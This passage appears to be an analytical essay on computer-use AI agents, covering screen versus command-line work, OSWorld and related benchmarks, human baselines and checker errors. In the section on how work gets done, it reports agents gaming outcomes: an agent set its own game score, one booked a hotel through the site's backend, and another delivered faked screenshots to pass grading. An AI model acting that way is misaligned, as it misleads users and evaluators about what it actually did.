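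One reply Patel considered is that companies need this clumsy training only to build an automated AI researcher, which will then work out a better way to learn. He thought it very unlikely that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem people have worked on for most of a century. He also pointed out that an AI researcher doesn't need to be good at PowerPoint.

The other reply is that it's cheaper to teach a skill once and copy it to every user. Patel accepted this for common tools such as browsers, but argued that most jobs depend on skills particular to one company. His example was a biologist who has to judge whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher said over dinner that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel answered that nobody will build a separate training pipeline for every small judgement in every laboratory.

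The point about the laboratory is a good one. The inference from the companies' behaviour is weaker, because practice can be worth buying even for a model that generalises well, just as employers send capable people on Excel courses. Practice environments have also become cheap enough to build that their existence proves little about how well models generalise. *Gym-Anything* has AI agents turn existing software into practice environments, and covers more than 200 applications with over 10,000 tasks.

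*AutoGUIWorld* (2026) creates training data without running the software. One model plans a task, and an image generator draws each new screen. Training on these generated screens raised a model's score from 14.0% to 32.2% on ScienceBoard, a benchmark that uses real scientific programs.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover, compared with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI changed two settings for its own model, and puzzles give much quicker feedback than accounting work does. Still, the result makes it harder to argue that these models can't work out an unfamiliar environment on the spot. Researchers can test directly whether they can do so with ordinary software.

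In *OSExpert*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on Tableau, a data visualisation program that rarely appears in training data, and on MiniWord, a word processor they built with an odd layout and unusual icons. The five agents, one based on GPT-5, completed between 0 and 6% of the tasks. Human experts, who had practised beforehand, took an average of 16 seconds per task in Tableau and 48 in MiniWord.

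The low scores can't all be due to a failure to generalise to unfamiliar software, because the same agents completed only 0 to 8% of longer tasks in LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP, both of which are common in training data.

Liu and colleagues let an agent explore each program before attempting the tasks. It tried the menus and controls one after another, saved successful sequences as skills, and recorded what it couldn't do. With these notes, it completed 23% of the tasks in Tableau and 30% in MiniWord. It did worse on tasks that needed fine control, such as selecting an exact stretch of text or tracing an object's outline, completing 14% in GIMP and 10% in LibreOffice. These scores rose to 28% and 26% when the researchers added ready-made routines for such actions, some of which call a separate program to find an object's edges.

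Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents*, kept the tasks the same but changed the software, using newer and older versions of LibreOffice, Windows in place of Linux, and a lower screen resolution. Scores fell by as much as 51% in relative terms. That may be only a few points, because the models were small and had low scores to begin with. Still, a person would hardly notice some of the software changes.

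The models then practised in one program at a time and were tested in six. The table shows the results for two models after they practised in KAlgebra, a mathematics program.

| Program tested | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| KAlgebra | 10.8% → 28.0% | 9.7% → 26.9% |
| Thunderbird (email) | 35.5% → 48.9% | 51.1% → 62.2% |
| LibreOffice Writer | 15.7% → 16.9% | 18.9% → 28.5% |
| LibreOffice Impress | 31.1% → 30.8% | 27.0% → 30.1% |
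| LibreOffice Calc | 6.5% → 5.3% | 15.3% → 17.1% |
| Celestia (astronomy) | 17.2% → 14.2% | 10.1% → 8.1% |

Both models gained 17.2 points in KAlgebra, where they had practised. In the other five programs, UI-TARS gained an average of 2.0 points and Qwen3-VL gained 4.7, so some skill carried over. The gains didn't follow any obvious similarity between programs. Both models got slightly worse at Celestia, the other scientific program in the set. The big improvement in email may be partly luck, since the gaps between scores suggest that the test had only about 15 tasks. Xue and colleagues think the models learned general habits, such as how to explore and when to stop repeating themselves.

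About 80% of the models' parameters barely changed. The first layer of the part that processes images changed a good deal, while the first layers of the language part hardly changed. This is only indirect evidence, but it fits the idea that a model has to adjust more to read a new program's screen than to understand the request.

GPT-5 wrote all the practice tasks and a smaller model graded the attempts, which removes much of the labour that Patel objected to. But after three rounds of training, each with 256 new tasks and several attempts per task, UI-TARS still failed nearly three-quarters of the tasks it was given in KAlgebra, a program most people could learn to use in an afternoon.

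## If a model writes code instead of clicking, is it using the computer?

An agent that gets lost in a program's menus can sometimes edit the file with a few lines of Python instead. If a benchmark counts this as a success, a rising score may reflect better coding more than better use of the screen.

### Two hundred prices

Suppose cells B2 to B201 of a sales sheet hold 200 prices, and someone asks an agent to raise them all by 5%. The agent could retype them one at a time. If it gets each entry right 99.9% of the time, it has an 82% chance of getting them all right. An experienced person would type =B2*1.05 in an empty column, fill the formula down, paste the results over the original prices as plain values, clear the extra column and save. That takes perhaps a dozen actions, several of them in menus where a click can go wrong.

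An agent with a command line can run this instead:

```
from openpyxl import load_workbook
book = load_workbook("sales.xlsx")
sheet = book["Sales"]
for row in range(2, 202):
    cell = sheet.cell(row, 2)
    cell.value = round(cell.value * 1.05, 2)
book.save("sales.xlsx")
```

The script treats every row the same way and would work just as well on 20,000 rows. But if one of the prices is a formula, Python receives the formula's text instead of a number and stops with an error. And if LibreOffice already has the file open, its window keeps showing the old prices. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that edited a text document correctly from the command line, saw the old version in LibreOffice, decided that the edit had failed and overwrote the good file.

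Code can also help an agent finish a task that it fails to finish using only the screen. In an example from *CUA-Universe* (2026), an agent had to change one setting in the code editor VS Code. With only the screen, it searched the settings pages until it had used up its 60 actions. When it also had a command line, it wrote the new value into the settings file and finished in 17 steps.

### OSWorld from the command line

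OSWorld's checkers mostly look only at the final state, so a script can earn the same score as a long series of clicks.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed OSWorld's 361 tasks to see how many need the screen. About 15% need only a terminal, the window for typing commands. In another 30%, an agent can replace much of the clicking with commands and Python scripts. In one such task, the agent must fill every blank cell in a block of a spreadsheet with the value above it. It has to find out which file is open, but a script can do the rest. One author sorted every task and the other checked a random sample, so these shares depend on judgment.

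Leaving code tools out of the harness doesn't fully prevent a model from writing code instead of clicking. Epoch AI saw some models download Python packages for editing spreadsheets even though their harness had no code tool. An agent that controls the mouse and keyboard can open a terminal and type commands.

*Towards Universal Digital Agents* (May 2026), a blog post, tested how well two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, could complete desktop tasks through code alone. The agents ran inside the OSWorld-Verified desktops and received the benchmark's instructions, with nothing added for controlling the screen. Codex, running GPT-5.5, completed 54.0% of the tasks, and Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, completed 49.9%. After an audit of the results, the scores rose to 71.8% and 68.5%. The same two models had scored 78.7% and 78.0% when using the screen, but the post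 gives no audited figures for those runs, so the remaining gap of 7 to 10 points may be misleading.

Li, Zhou and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running GPT-5.5 both ways on the same tasks and grading both runs with the same judge. The judge, also GPT-5.5, inspected the live desktop and decided whether the user got what they asked for, by any route. The researchers then reviewed its reasoning by hand. It credited some LibreOffice work that OSWorld's own checkers missed, and rejected some fake image edits that they accepted. Such missed credit probably explains much of the rise in the May audit.

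| Application | Command line | Screen |
|---|---|---|
| GIMP (image editing) | 57.7% | 42.3% |
| VS Code | 82.6% | 72.7% |
| LibreOffice Impress | 89.4% | 82.6% |
| VLC (media player) | 76.5% | 70.6% |
| Chrome | 72.5% | 70.2% |
| LibreOffice Calc | 91.5% | 89.4% |
| Operating system | 70.8% | 69.6% |
| Several applications | 79.2% | 83.7% |
| Thunderbird (email) | 73.3% | 78.6% |
| LibreOffice Writer | 78.3% | 87.0% |
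| All tasks | 79.1% | 77.3% |

The command-line agent did worst at image editing, but the screen agent did even worse there. The command-line agent scored lower than the screen agent in Writer, in email and on tasks that span several applications, but the differences are small. The Writer percentages are consistent with 18 successes against 20 out of 23 tasks. The command-line agent's overall lead of 1.8 points doesn't show that code is better either, because the judge sometimes missed the screen agent's correct refusals of impossible tasks. The difference in effort is clearer, with the command-line agent averaging 14 model calls per task and the screen agent averaging 29 turns.

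Epoch AI's estimate that 45% of the tasks could be done without real use of the screen now looks too low. Even if the command-line agent passed all of those tasks, it must also have passed about a third of the benchmark that Epoch AI expected to need the screen. An automation interface helped the agent by letting it control the browser through code.

### When the commands run out

OSWorld favours code because most of its programs are free software with documented file formats. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave code less of an advantage in *GUI vs. CLI*, which used 440 tasks in 18 applications. They barred the command-line agents from writing scripts that changed files directly. The agents had to use a ready-made set of commands for each application, much as an outside program relies on an API.

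GPT-5.4 completed 59.1% of the tasks using the screen and 24.3% using the commands. The newer GPT-5.5, which the researchers tested only with commands, completed 48.2%. The main limit was the commands, which could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions the checkers tested. When the researchers added missing commands, GPT-5.5 completed 69.3% of the tasks. They used the checkers to decide what to add, so 69.3% is closer to an upper limit than to what to expect in practice.

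The best screen agent was far ahead of the best command-line agent on web tasks, at 88.2% against 35.3%, and also did better with audio and slides. The command-line agent was ahead on computer-aided design and, surprisingly, slightly ahead on visual design, because many of those tasks involved shapes, labels and connectors that a command can specify exactly.

*OpenComputer* (2026) found a smaller gap on 343 tasks chosen as suitable for the command line. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 73.0% by screen and 67.2% by command line, but averaged 622 seconds by screen and 141 by command line. On phones, *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) found that 103 of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks can be completed without using the screen, while the other 13 require it.

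### Program state before pixels

*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) presents a harness built on the idea that an agent should first inspect the program's state, meaning the files, databases and page source that hold a task's data. Many different states can produce the same screenshot, so even a model that reads the screenshot perfectly can't always recover the state from it. For example, a spreadsheet total looks the same whether the cell contains a number or a formula. A person can click on the cell to see the formula, but that is an extra step for every cell.

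StateAct divides the work between several agents. The main agent, which was Claude Opus 4.8 in the primary tests, has a command line, Python and a file editor but no mouse. It looks for where an application stores its data and makes changes there. If it can't find the data, or if the task needs something like dragging an object on a canvas, it passes that part of the task to a second agent that works from screenshots. Another agent handles web pages, mostly through their source.

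When the main agent declares the task finished, a separate checker reads the instruction and inspects what is on the machine. It never sees the main agent's account of its work. In one case, the checker found that only 8 of 14 imported events had reached the calendar's storage and sent the main agent back to fix the problem.

On OSWorld 2.0, StateAct raised the share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 completed in full from 20.6% to 26.9%, and its partial score from 54.8% to 61.6%. The cost fell from about $72 to about $7.80 a task. The screenshot agent took part in only 28 of the 108 tasks. On the short tasks of OSWorld-Verified, StateAct made almost no difference, with 78.4% completed against 77.3%.

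Code alone wasn't enough. A version with only a command line had a partial score of 45.9%, while the same model reached 54.8% from screenshots. The command-line version also lacked the checker and the helper agents, so the missing screen may explain only part of its lower score.

The paper's largest gains appear when SFR-CUA, a screen model with 31 billion parameters, is compared with StateAct using SFR-CUA as its screenshot agent. On OSWorld-Verified, SFR-CUA alone has a partial score of 66.9%, and the combined system reaches 81.1%. On OSWorld 2.0, the figures are 7.6% and 43.2%. Claude Opus 4.8 is the main agent in the combined system and carries out most of each task, so these aren't gains for a 31-billion-parameter model.

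Replacing Claude with SFR-CUA as StateAct's screenshot agent lowered the system's partial score on OSWorld 2.0 from 61.6% to 43.2%, below Claude Opus 4.8's score without StateAct. Skill at using the screen therefore seems to matter even in a system that seldom uses it. But the drop is surprisingly large for an agent that took part in 28 tasks, so some of it may have another cause.

### Choosing between code and clicks

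An agent with both a screen and a command line has to decide when to use each, and current models often choose badly. *MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a Linux desktop filled with the emails, bank transactions and other records of Michael Scott, the manager in the sitcom *The Office*. The desktop has 17 imitation web apps, and the 184 tasks are the sort people give a personal assistant, such as sending money to a friend or working out the owner's usual tip. A judge model reviews the agent's actions and screenshots to decide which of a task's requirements the agent met.

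Adding a command line raised the share of tasks that GPT-5.5 completed in full from 23.9% to 29.3%. This gain depended on a hint to use the command line for looking things up and the screen for doing the work. Without the hint, GPT-5.5's partial score was about 24 points lower than with the screen alone, because it tended to work out an answer in the command line and stop. The small model Qwen 3.5 9B fell from 20.2% to 7.0% in partial score. It kept mixing up the two tools' formats and making nonsensical requests.

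*Qwen-CUA* reports a similar experiment on the same benchmark. Giving the Qwen-CUA model a command line cut its average number of turns from 63.6 to 49.1, but also lowered its score from 58.7 to 55.1. The general model Qwen3.7's score fell more, from 51.6 to 41.8. The Qwen team thinks the models haven't yet learned when to switch between the screen and the command line, and expects further training to fix this. That is plausible, since Qwen-CUA had trained to work from the screen alone.

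The grading may also explain some of the loss, because MyPCBench often requires a result that is visible on the screen. In one task, a Claude model read a project board through commands in the browser's console but never opened the three projects on screen, and the judge marked it down. That would be harsh if the user only wanted the information. On other tasks, the user wanted something changed, such as a card moved to another column, but the agent read the data and stopped.

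Li, Zhou and colleagues designed WeaveBench's 114 tasks to require both the screen and the command line. In one task, the agent has to play a desktop game to find a fault in the physics and then correct the source code. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 1.8% of the tasks with only the screen, 3.5% with only the command line and 35.1% with both. The best combination of model and harness, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, passed 41.2%. These figures don't measure how common such work is, because every task was chosen to need both. The screen-only score might also have been higher if the screenshots hadn't filled up the model's input before the task ended.

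GPT-5.5 often moved the mouse by running commands, even though it had a tool for clicking. Counting those commands as screen actions raises the share of screen actions in its work from 34% to 63%. So the form of an action can be a poor guide to whether an agent is using the screen. A script that clicks at (312, 268) still depends on someone finding the right spot in a screenshot.

### Does it matter how the work gets done?

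A script is the better tool for someone who wants 200 prices changed. People who can write scripts also use them for such jobs, and we still say they are using the computer. *OSWORLD 2.0* scoring is largely consistent with this view, since it tests the final state and accepts any valid route. The Qwen team similarly recommends code wherever it works and the screen for everything else.

Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) argues the opposite. Steelman Labs is developing a rival kind of agent, in which a separate system handles fast hand-eye control, so it has an interest in showing that current agents are bad at clicking. Its examples are still worth taking seriously. On an OSWorld 2.0 task that involved booking a hotel suite, GPT-5.5 read the site's code, found the address where the booking page sends requests and sent the reservation there directly. On another task, Claude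 Opus 4.7 had to play a game and tried to set its own score to 150.

Steelman Labs argues that models take these detours because they can't operate an interface as a person does, and that some tasks can't be done that way. It also calls larger models and more tokens a dead end, which contradicts Amodei's forecast. As evidence, it cites WebGames, a set of simple web tasks that need ordinary reaction time and mouse control. People succeed on more than 95% of them and models do far worse, though the company doesn't give the models' scores.

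Some of these claims go further than the evidence. Steelman Labs says that agents bypassed the interface in most OSWorld 2.0 tasks, but it gives only a few examples and no count. It also says direct clicking would be cheaper, whereas StateAct cut costs by about 90% by clicking less. Clicking might be cheaper if models were much faster at it. Models can also do a lot through the screen. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* showed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% among systems with no separate channel for code.

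Studies of why agents fail seem to count against Steelman Labs as well. *OSWORLD 2.0* attributes failures more to lost instructions and skipped checks than to basic screen control, and Li, Zhou and colleagues trace under 4% of failures to misread visual detail. But an agent that avoids a difficult screen can't misclick on it, so these studies could miss some of agents' weakness at using screens.

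Judging only the outcome can also reward cheating, as the attempt on the game score suggests. GPT-5.5 passed 53.5% of WeaveBench when Li, Zhou and colleagues judged only the files it delivered, but 33.3% when they also examined how it had worked, because many of the files were fakes, such as drawn images in place of real screenshots. *OSWORLD 2.0*'s developers looked for such loopholes before release, but they can't have been sure of finding them all. A direct request to a website can also skip checks built into its form, which matters much more for an expense claim than for a spreadsheet.

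The dispute is about tasks where code can't reach the data. If a sales sheet is on a remote machine with file transfer and the terminal switched off, the agent can't open it with Python and has to find column B on the screen and use the menus. Other tasks need the screen because timing matters, as when a pop-up moves before the agent can click it, or because the result is visual, such as the layout of a poster.

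Amodei valued the screen because it gives access to software that is hard to reach otherwise. A fair test of his forecast would therefore block the terminal, the browser's console and direct access to files, then measure how much the score falls. None of these experiments did all of that on long tasks. Whether an agent clicks or writes code matters less to a company choosing one, provided the company's own software allows those kinds of access.

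## What would count as human level?

Amodei's target was 80 to 90% of benchmark tasks, but developers commonly compare their agents with a lower human score, the 72.4% that a group of students earned on OSWorld in 2024. Agents have since passed that score. Whether this makes them human-level depends on what the students had to do and whether students are the right people to compare them with.

### Inside OSWorld

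*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a set of 369 tasks for Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux. Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours putting it together. They found many of the tasks in forums, tutorials and online videos, and made up others, especially ones that involve several programs. In total, 268 tasks need one program, such as Chrome or LibreOffice Calc, and 101 need several. Thirty of the 369 tasks are impossible, for example because the user wants a feature the program no longer has. The agent passes these by declaring that the task can't be done.

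Most real requests for help come in the middle of some work, so the tasks begin there too. For a task like the sales sheet, the agent would start with the spreadsheet already open in LibreOffice. When the agent stops, a program checks the final state of the machine. The benchmark has 134 checking functions, one of which reads Chrome's cookies to see whether the agent has deleted those from Amazon.

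Eight of the benchmark's tasks depend on Google Drive and often fail to start properly. XLANG Lab's website for the benchmark, *OSWorld*, lets developers leave them out, so some published scores are based on 361 tasks.

### The students behind the 72.4%

The human baseline was set by computer science students who had basic computer skills but hadn't seen the tasks or used the software before. Their median time was 112 seconds per task, though many tasks took 15 minutes or more. People tested the same way on 100 tasks from the web benchmark WebArena scored 88%, with a median time of 35 seconds.

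Xie and colleagues also report success rates by how long the task took. The counts below are whole numbers inferred from their percentages.

| Time people took | Success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 84.9% | 90 of 106 |
| 1 to 3 minutes | 81.1% | 120 of 148 |
| Over 3 minutes | 49.6% | 57 of 115 |
| All tasks | 72.4% | 267 of 369 |

More than half of the 102 failures came on tasks that took over three minutes. Those tasks weren't necessarily harder to begin with. A student who got lost in an unfamiliar menu would have taken longer, which would have put the task in the slow group.

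Xie and colleagues don't break down the reasons for failure, but they report that people often made careless mistakes in repetitive work such as copying, pasting and editing many cells. People also had trouble with tasks that suit a programmer, such as recording the computer's processor use for 30 seconds. *AndroidWorld* (2024) gives more detail on its own human baseline, for which two software engineers had one attempt at each phone task. Most of their errors came from misreading the instruction or from small slips such as typing the wrong file extension, and others came from unfamiliar screens. OSWorld still had hundreds of faults when the students took it, so some of their failures were probably not mistakes.

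People who prepare can do much better. For *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025), two graduate students worked out the steps for every OSWorld task, using the forum answers and tutorials the tasks came from and sometimes the benchmark's own reference solutions. They then carried out the steps by hand and passed all 369 tasks. So 72.4% is well below the best people can do, but 100% isn't a fair baseline either, since these students had more or less seen the answers.

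Human scores on other benchmarks vary just as much with the people and the tasks. In *ComponentBench* (2026), all three people who tried a set of 278 short tasks completed every one. In *UI-CUBE* (2025), people scored 97.9% on simple tasks but 61.2% on complex business tasks. Some had never used business systems such as Salesforce or SAP, and one mistake in more than 150 steps could fail the whole task. *UI-CUBE* calls 61.2% a realistic ceiling for current AI, but an agent that knows Salesforce could outscore people who don't.

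The human score also depends on the test's rules. *Windows Agent Arena* (2024) didn't let people look anything up online or ask for help. An office worker who couldn't find a menu would do one of these, and a model taking the same test can still use what it learned from manuals.

### What passing 72.4% shows

Simular (2025) announced in December that its agent had scored 72.6% on OSWorld, and described this as operating computers with "human-like reliability". That score beats the students' 72.36% by less than one of the test's 369 tasks. With so few tasks, a score near 72% also has a margin of error of about 4.6 points either way, if the tasks are a random sample of the work people do. *cua-speedrun* (2026) notes that several developers have since reported scores above the human figure on OSWorld-Verified, the repaired version of the test.

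Passing 72.4% by a clear margin means that, on average, the agent succeeds more often than a bright student who is new to the software at short tasks in common Linux programs. Such a score is also far above the 12.2% that the best model achieved when Xie and colleagues published the benchmark. The score doesn't measure how the agent compares with someone who uses the software every day, or how it would do on a long job. Epoch AI takes even a near-perfect score to mean only that a model can do simple, realistic tasks in Linux.

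The usual comparison also mixes two versions of the test. The students took the original OSWorld, but most recent agents have taken the repaired one. When the repaired version came out in July 2025, XLANG Lab compared the best system's score on it, 60.8%, with the human score on the original and concluded that the system had reached 84.4% of human capability. The repairs made instructions clearer and allowed more valid answers, so the students would probably do better on the new version.

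### When the checker is wrong

Xie and colleagues spent more than 400 hours checking their tasks before release, but XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes over 300 fixes, which took about ten people two months. Some tasks broke because websites changed. Shopping sites began to block automated visitors, and an internet speed test removed the export button that one task relied on. Other tasks had ambiguous instructions from the start. For example, "Fill all blank cells" could mean every empty cell in the sheet or only those in the table.

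Some checkers rejected good work. One task asked for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document. Selecting both paragraphs together also changed the spacing of the empty line between them, while selecting them one at a time did not. Both results are reasonable, but a checker with one reference file accepts only one. The team mostly changed the checkers rather than the tasks, to keep new scores close to old ones.

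Scores had also become hard to compare because research groups ran their own copies of the benchmark. Some groups fixed or altered tasks without telling anyone, and the speed of a group's machines could affect its results. XLANG Lab now offers to run groups' agents itself, under the same conditions.

The repairs didn't remove every error. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined the screenshots and actions from 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two AI models judged every run, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed. In total, 23 of the 150 verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 of these, the agent had done the task but the checker didn't recognize it. In the other seven, the task was broken, as when an OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine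 that has no battery.

On the repaired version of OSWorld, 10 of the 57 runs marked as failures (17.5%) were marked wrongly. The estimates are rough. The overall figure of 15.3% has an error range of 10.4% to 22.0%, and individual judges' figures ranged from 7.7% to 20.2% on the 104 runs they all reviewed.

Suppose an agent passes 80 of 100 tasks. If 15.3% of the other 20 verdicts are wrong, about three of the failures weren't the agent's fault, and its score should be about 83%. Strictly, broken tasks should be dropped instead of counted as successes, but that still gives about 82.5%. If the same error rate applied to the students' failures, their score would rise from 72.4% to 76.6%. They would gain more than the agent because they had more failures to correct.

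As agents improve, faults in the test rather than weaknesses in the agent probably also account for a growing share of failures. If three tasks in every 100 fail whatever the agent does, they make up 6% of the failures of an agent that scores 50%, but 30% of the failures of one that scores 90%.

This correction can only raise scores, because Dong and colleagues didn't audit any passes. *Veritas* (2026) looked for both wrong passes and wrong failures in the checkers of six agent benchmarks and found more that were too lenient than too strict. For 27 of 82 tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional jobs, the checker accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one. The checker for one genetics task didn't deduct marks for genes that didn't belong in the answer. But an AI agent wrote test answers specifically to expose such faults, so the audit shows that these errors can happen,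 not how often they do.

A few wrong passes are enough to cancel the correction. If 5% of the agent's 80 passes were undeserved, it would lose four points and gain three, ending at 79%. In the experts' review of 100 OSWorld attempts by ScaleCUA's models, correcting both kinds of error would have raised the score by four points. Scoring errors can therefore shift a score by a few points in either direction. That is too little to explain the rise from 12% to over 80%, but it could easily change whether an agent at 73% has beaten the students.

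### Training on the test

Training on the test tasks helps only the developer who does it, unlike errors in checkers, which affect everyone who takes the test. AGI, Inc.'s *The World's Most Capable Computer Agent* (October 2025) announced a score of 76.3% on OSWorld, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at 61.4% on the repaired version. The company was little known, and at least one outside observer suspected it of training on the benchmark. The company continued to claim the result after it disappeared from the OSWorld-Verified leaderboard, but none of this proves the suspicion.

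Developers can easily train on OSWorld's own tasks, because anyone can download them and their checkers. They can also do so by accident, if their practice tasks include close copies. Epoch AI rates the risk as medium. Agents with internet access can also come across the test's instructions or answers during a run. Dong and colleagues recommend blocking outside websites where a task doesn't need them.

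New tests offer some protection against developers training on a benchmark's tasks, because they can't train on tasks that nobody has written yet. New tests also give a better idea of whether the skill extends beyond the old benchmark.

### Partial credit

Tests of longer jobs usually check several things per task, which allows two kinds of score. Epoch AI defines them for OSWorld 2.0, whose tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The binary score is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every check. The partial score is the share of checks it passes in each task, averaged across tasks.

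Suppose a test has ten tasks with ten equally weighted checks each, and an agent passes nine checks in every task. Its binary score is 0% and its partial score is 90%. A second agent that completes nine tasks and achieves nothing in the tenth scores 90% on both. The first agent leaves something to fix in every task, and the user may have to go through all ten to find it, so the second agent is more useful unless the checks the first one fails are always trivial.

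*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that measures intermediate progress. Its 305 tasks are divided into 2,814 subgoals, and the agent must usually finish one subgoal before it can start the next. On the original OSWorld, an agent that fails at the first stage and one that fails at the ninth can both score zero, but OSWorld-Pro shows the difference between them.

People spent over 5,000 hours labelling what agents did at each step. The researchers used these labels to test an AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, which then graded all the models. Its judgments of whether a subgoal was complete matched the human labels 94.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for a second person. It was much worse at recognising impossible subgoals, so the final scores rely on human labels to identify them.

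Claude Opus 5 completed every achievable subgoal in 75.7% of the tasks, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. The drop reflects different tasks as well as stricter scoring. These tasks involve an average of 3.45 programs instead of 1.34, and 79 of them run on less common versions of Linux or unusual desktops. The students' 72.4% doesn't apply to these tasks, so 75.7% can't count as above or below human level.

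The open model MiniMax M3 fell much further, from 75.2% on OSWorld to 28.9% on OSWorld-Pro, and its gap with Claude Opus 5 grew from about 8 points to 47. M3's training may have focused on tasks like those in OSWorld, or the model may be bad at longer jobs. Either way, its OSWorld score was above the human baseline but was a poor predictor of its performance on slightly different work.

The choice between binary and partial scores can change which model looks better. GPT-5.6 Sol completed more subgoals than Claude Opus 5 (93.1% against 85.6%), but Claude finished slightly more whole tasks (75.7% against 74.8%), so GPT-5.6 Sol's failures were more often near misses. However, GPT-5.6 Sol was also the judge. Wang and colleagues dismiss the worry that it favours its own work because it placed itself below four other models on whole tasks. But the three GPT-5.6 models took the top three places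 on subgoals, so some favouritism is still possible.

### Which people, and which jobs?

"Human level" could mean at least six things, and an agent might meet one standard years before another.

| Standard | What the agent would have to show |
|---|---|
| The average untrained person | A better score than newcomers to the software on the same version of the test |
| A competent office worker | A score as good as that of people who use the programs at work |
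| A specialist in the software | Near-perfect results, including on rarely used features |
| Equal time and cost | The same results without taking longer or costing more |
| Every task rather than the average | Success on each task that people can reliably do |
| Work an employer would accept | Results that hold up when someone inspects the whole job |

Agents that score well above 80% on OSWorld-Verified almost certainly meet the standard of the untrained person, at least for short tasks on Linux. That standard is low, because employers expect a bookkeeper, for example, to have used a spreadsheet program before.

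A competent office worker is probably closest to what most people mean by human level. Xie and colleagues didn't test such workers, who would presumably score between the students' 72.4% and the 100% of the pair who had worked out the answers. Amodei's 80 to 90% is in that range, so it is a reasonable guess at the workers' score. Researchers could check this by testing people who use LibreOffice or email all day. *OS-Omni* (2026) recommends giving people the same prepared starting state and checker as the models, and excluding attempts that fail because the machine crashed.

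A specialist would be harder to match. The 100% in OSWorld-Human shows what is possible when someone knows exactly which steps to take, and a specialist knows many of those steps from memory. OSWorld would be a weak test of whether AI meets this standard, since most of its tasks don't need a specialist.

**Time.** Early agents were far too slow to pass as human. Abhyankar and colleagues found that an agent took 12 minutes to set two paragraphs to double spacing, a task they estimated would take someone with basic computer experience under 30 seconds. They timed two leading agents of 2025 on 39 OSWorld tasks. Calls to large models, to plan the next step and to judge the plan or the result, took nearly all the time, while mouse and keyboard actions took hardly any. Later steps took longer than early ones because the model had to process a growing history each time.

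They also compared the number of steps agents and people take. In their efficiency score, a successful task counts as the steps a person needs divided by the steps the agent took, so a five-step task that takes an agent 15 steps counts as a third of a success. The score falls further if the agent takes many steps on tasks it fails. The best agent completed 41.4% of the tasks but had an efficiency score of 15.6%, or 9.6% if each of a person's steps could include several actions.

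Abhyankar and colleagues conclude that the leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times more steps than necessary. Those figures are the 41.4% divided by each of the two efficiency scores, so they reflect the penalty for failed tasks as well as extra steps. *ComponentBench* has a cleaner and more recent comparison. On tasks they completed, agents took 1.27 to 3.02 times as many actions as a person, while people differed from one another by only about 5%.

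An agent that takes twice as many actions as a person can still finish first if each action is quick. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that GPT-6 Astra works through spreadsheets, forms and web pages "often at superhuman speed" (Fortune, 2026). That was a launch-day description, not a timed comparison with people, but the 12-minute edit is clearly out of date as a guide to the best models. Speed also matters less when nobody is waiting, so an agent that takes an hour overnight may suit an office well.

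Dong and colleagues suggest measuring cost as total spending, including on failed attempts, divided by the number of successes. On OSWorld-Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 74.4% of the tasks at $0.51 per attempt, and the larger GPT-5.6 Sol completed 74.8% at $9.56. That comes to $0.69 per completed task for Luna and $12.78 for Sol. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, $0.69 buys a little over a minute of a person's time and $12.78 buys about 26 minutes, so Luna is cheaper than a person for almost any task, while Sol is cheaper only for long ones. Neither figure includes the cost of having someone check the work. *cua-speedrun* compares agents on performance, time and cost together, which would also be a sensible way to compare them with people.

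**Every task.** An average can hide failures on tasks that any person could do. An agent that scores 83.4% fails about 61 of OSWorld's 369 tasks. If all 61 were among the 267 that the students completed, the agent would fail 23% of what beginners can do while scoring 11 points above their average. The real overlap is probably smaller, but different tasks are hard for people and agents. The agents that Xie and colleagues tested in 2024 had trouble erasing the highlighting in a document, which people found easy, but did better than people on tasks that the agents could solve with a command.

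Taken literally, this standard is too strict, since the students themselves failed tasks that other people could do. A sensible version would require the agent to consistently complete the tasks that nearly all competent people complete. Identifying those tasks requires several people's results on each task instead of one overall average, and few benchmarks collect such results.

One possible standard is whether an employer would accept the work. An employer would also object to damage that a checker doesn't look for. Dong and colleagues point out that almost no benchmark tests whether a profession would accept the finished work. They want experts in each field to write both the tasks and the criteria for judging the work.

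The closest large test, *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), let users set their own tasks and judge the results. Users got a cloud desktop on which they could open programs, upload files and type a request. Two anonymous agents then attempted the request on identical machines. The user watched the recordings, marked each attempt correct or incorrect, and chose the better one. The researchers kept 2,201 votes from 1,058 people, most of them paid, on 12 agents.

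Users marked about half of the best agents' attempts correct, with 52.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 52.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. The agents also ranked differently than on OSWorld. CoAct-1, which can write code as well as click, led OSWorld-Verified in July 2025 with 60.8%, but came fifth with users, who marked 41.8% of its attempts correct. It had only 110 votes, so its exact place is uncertain. The researchers found that agents with extra tools often chose the wrong one or misused it on real users' requests. They also found that rankings shifted between requests that resembled OSWorld's tasks and those that didn't.

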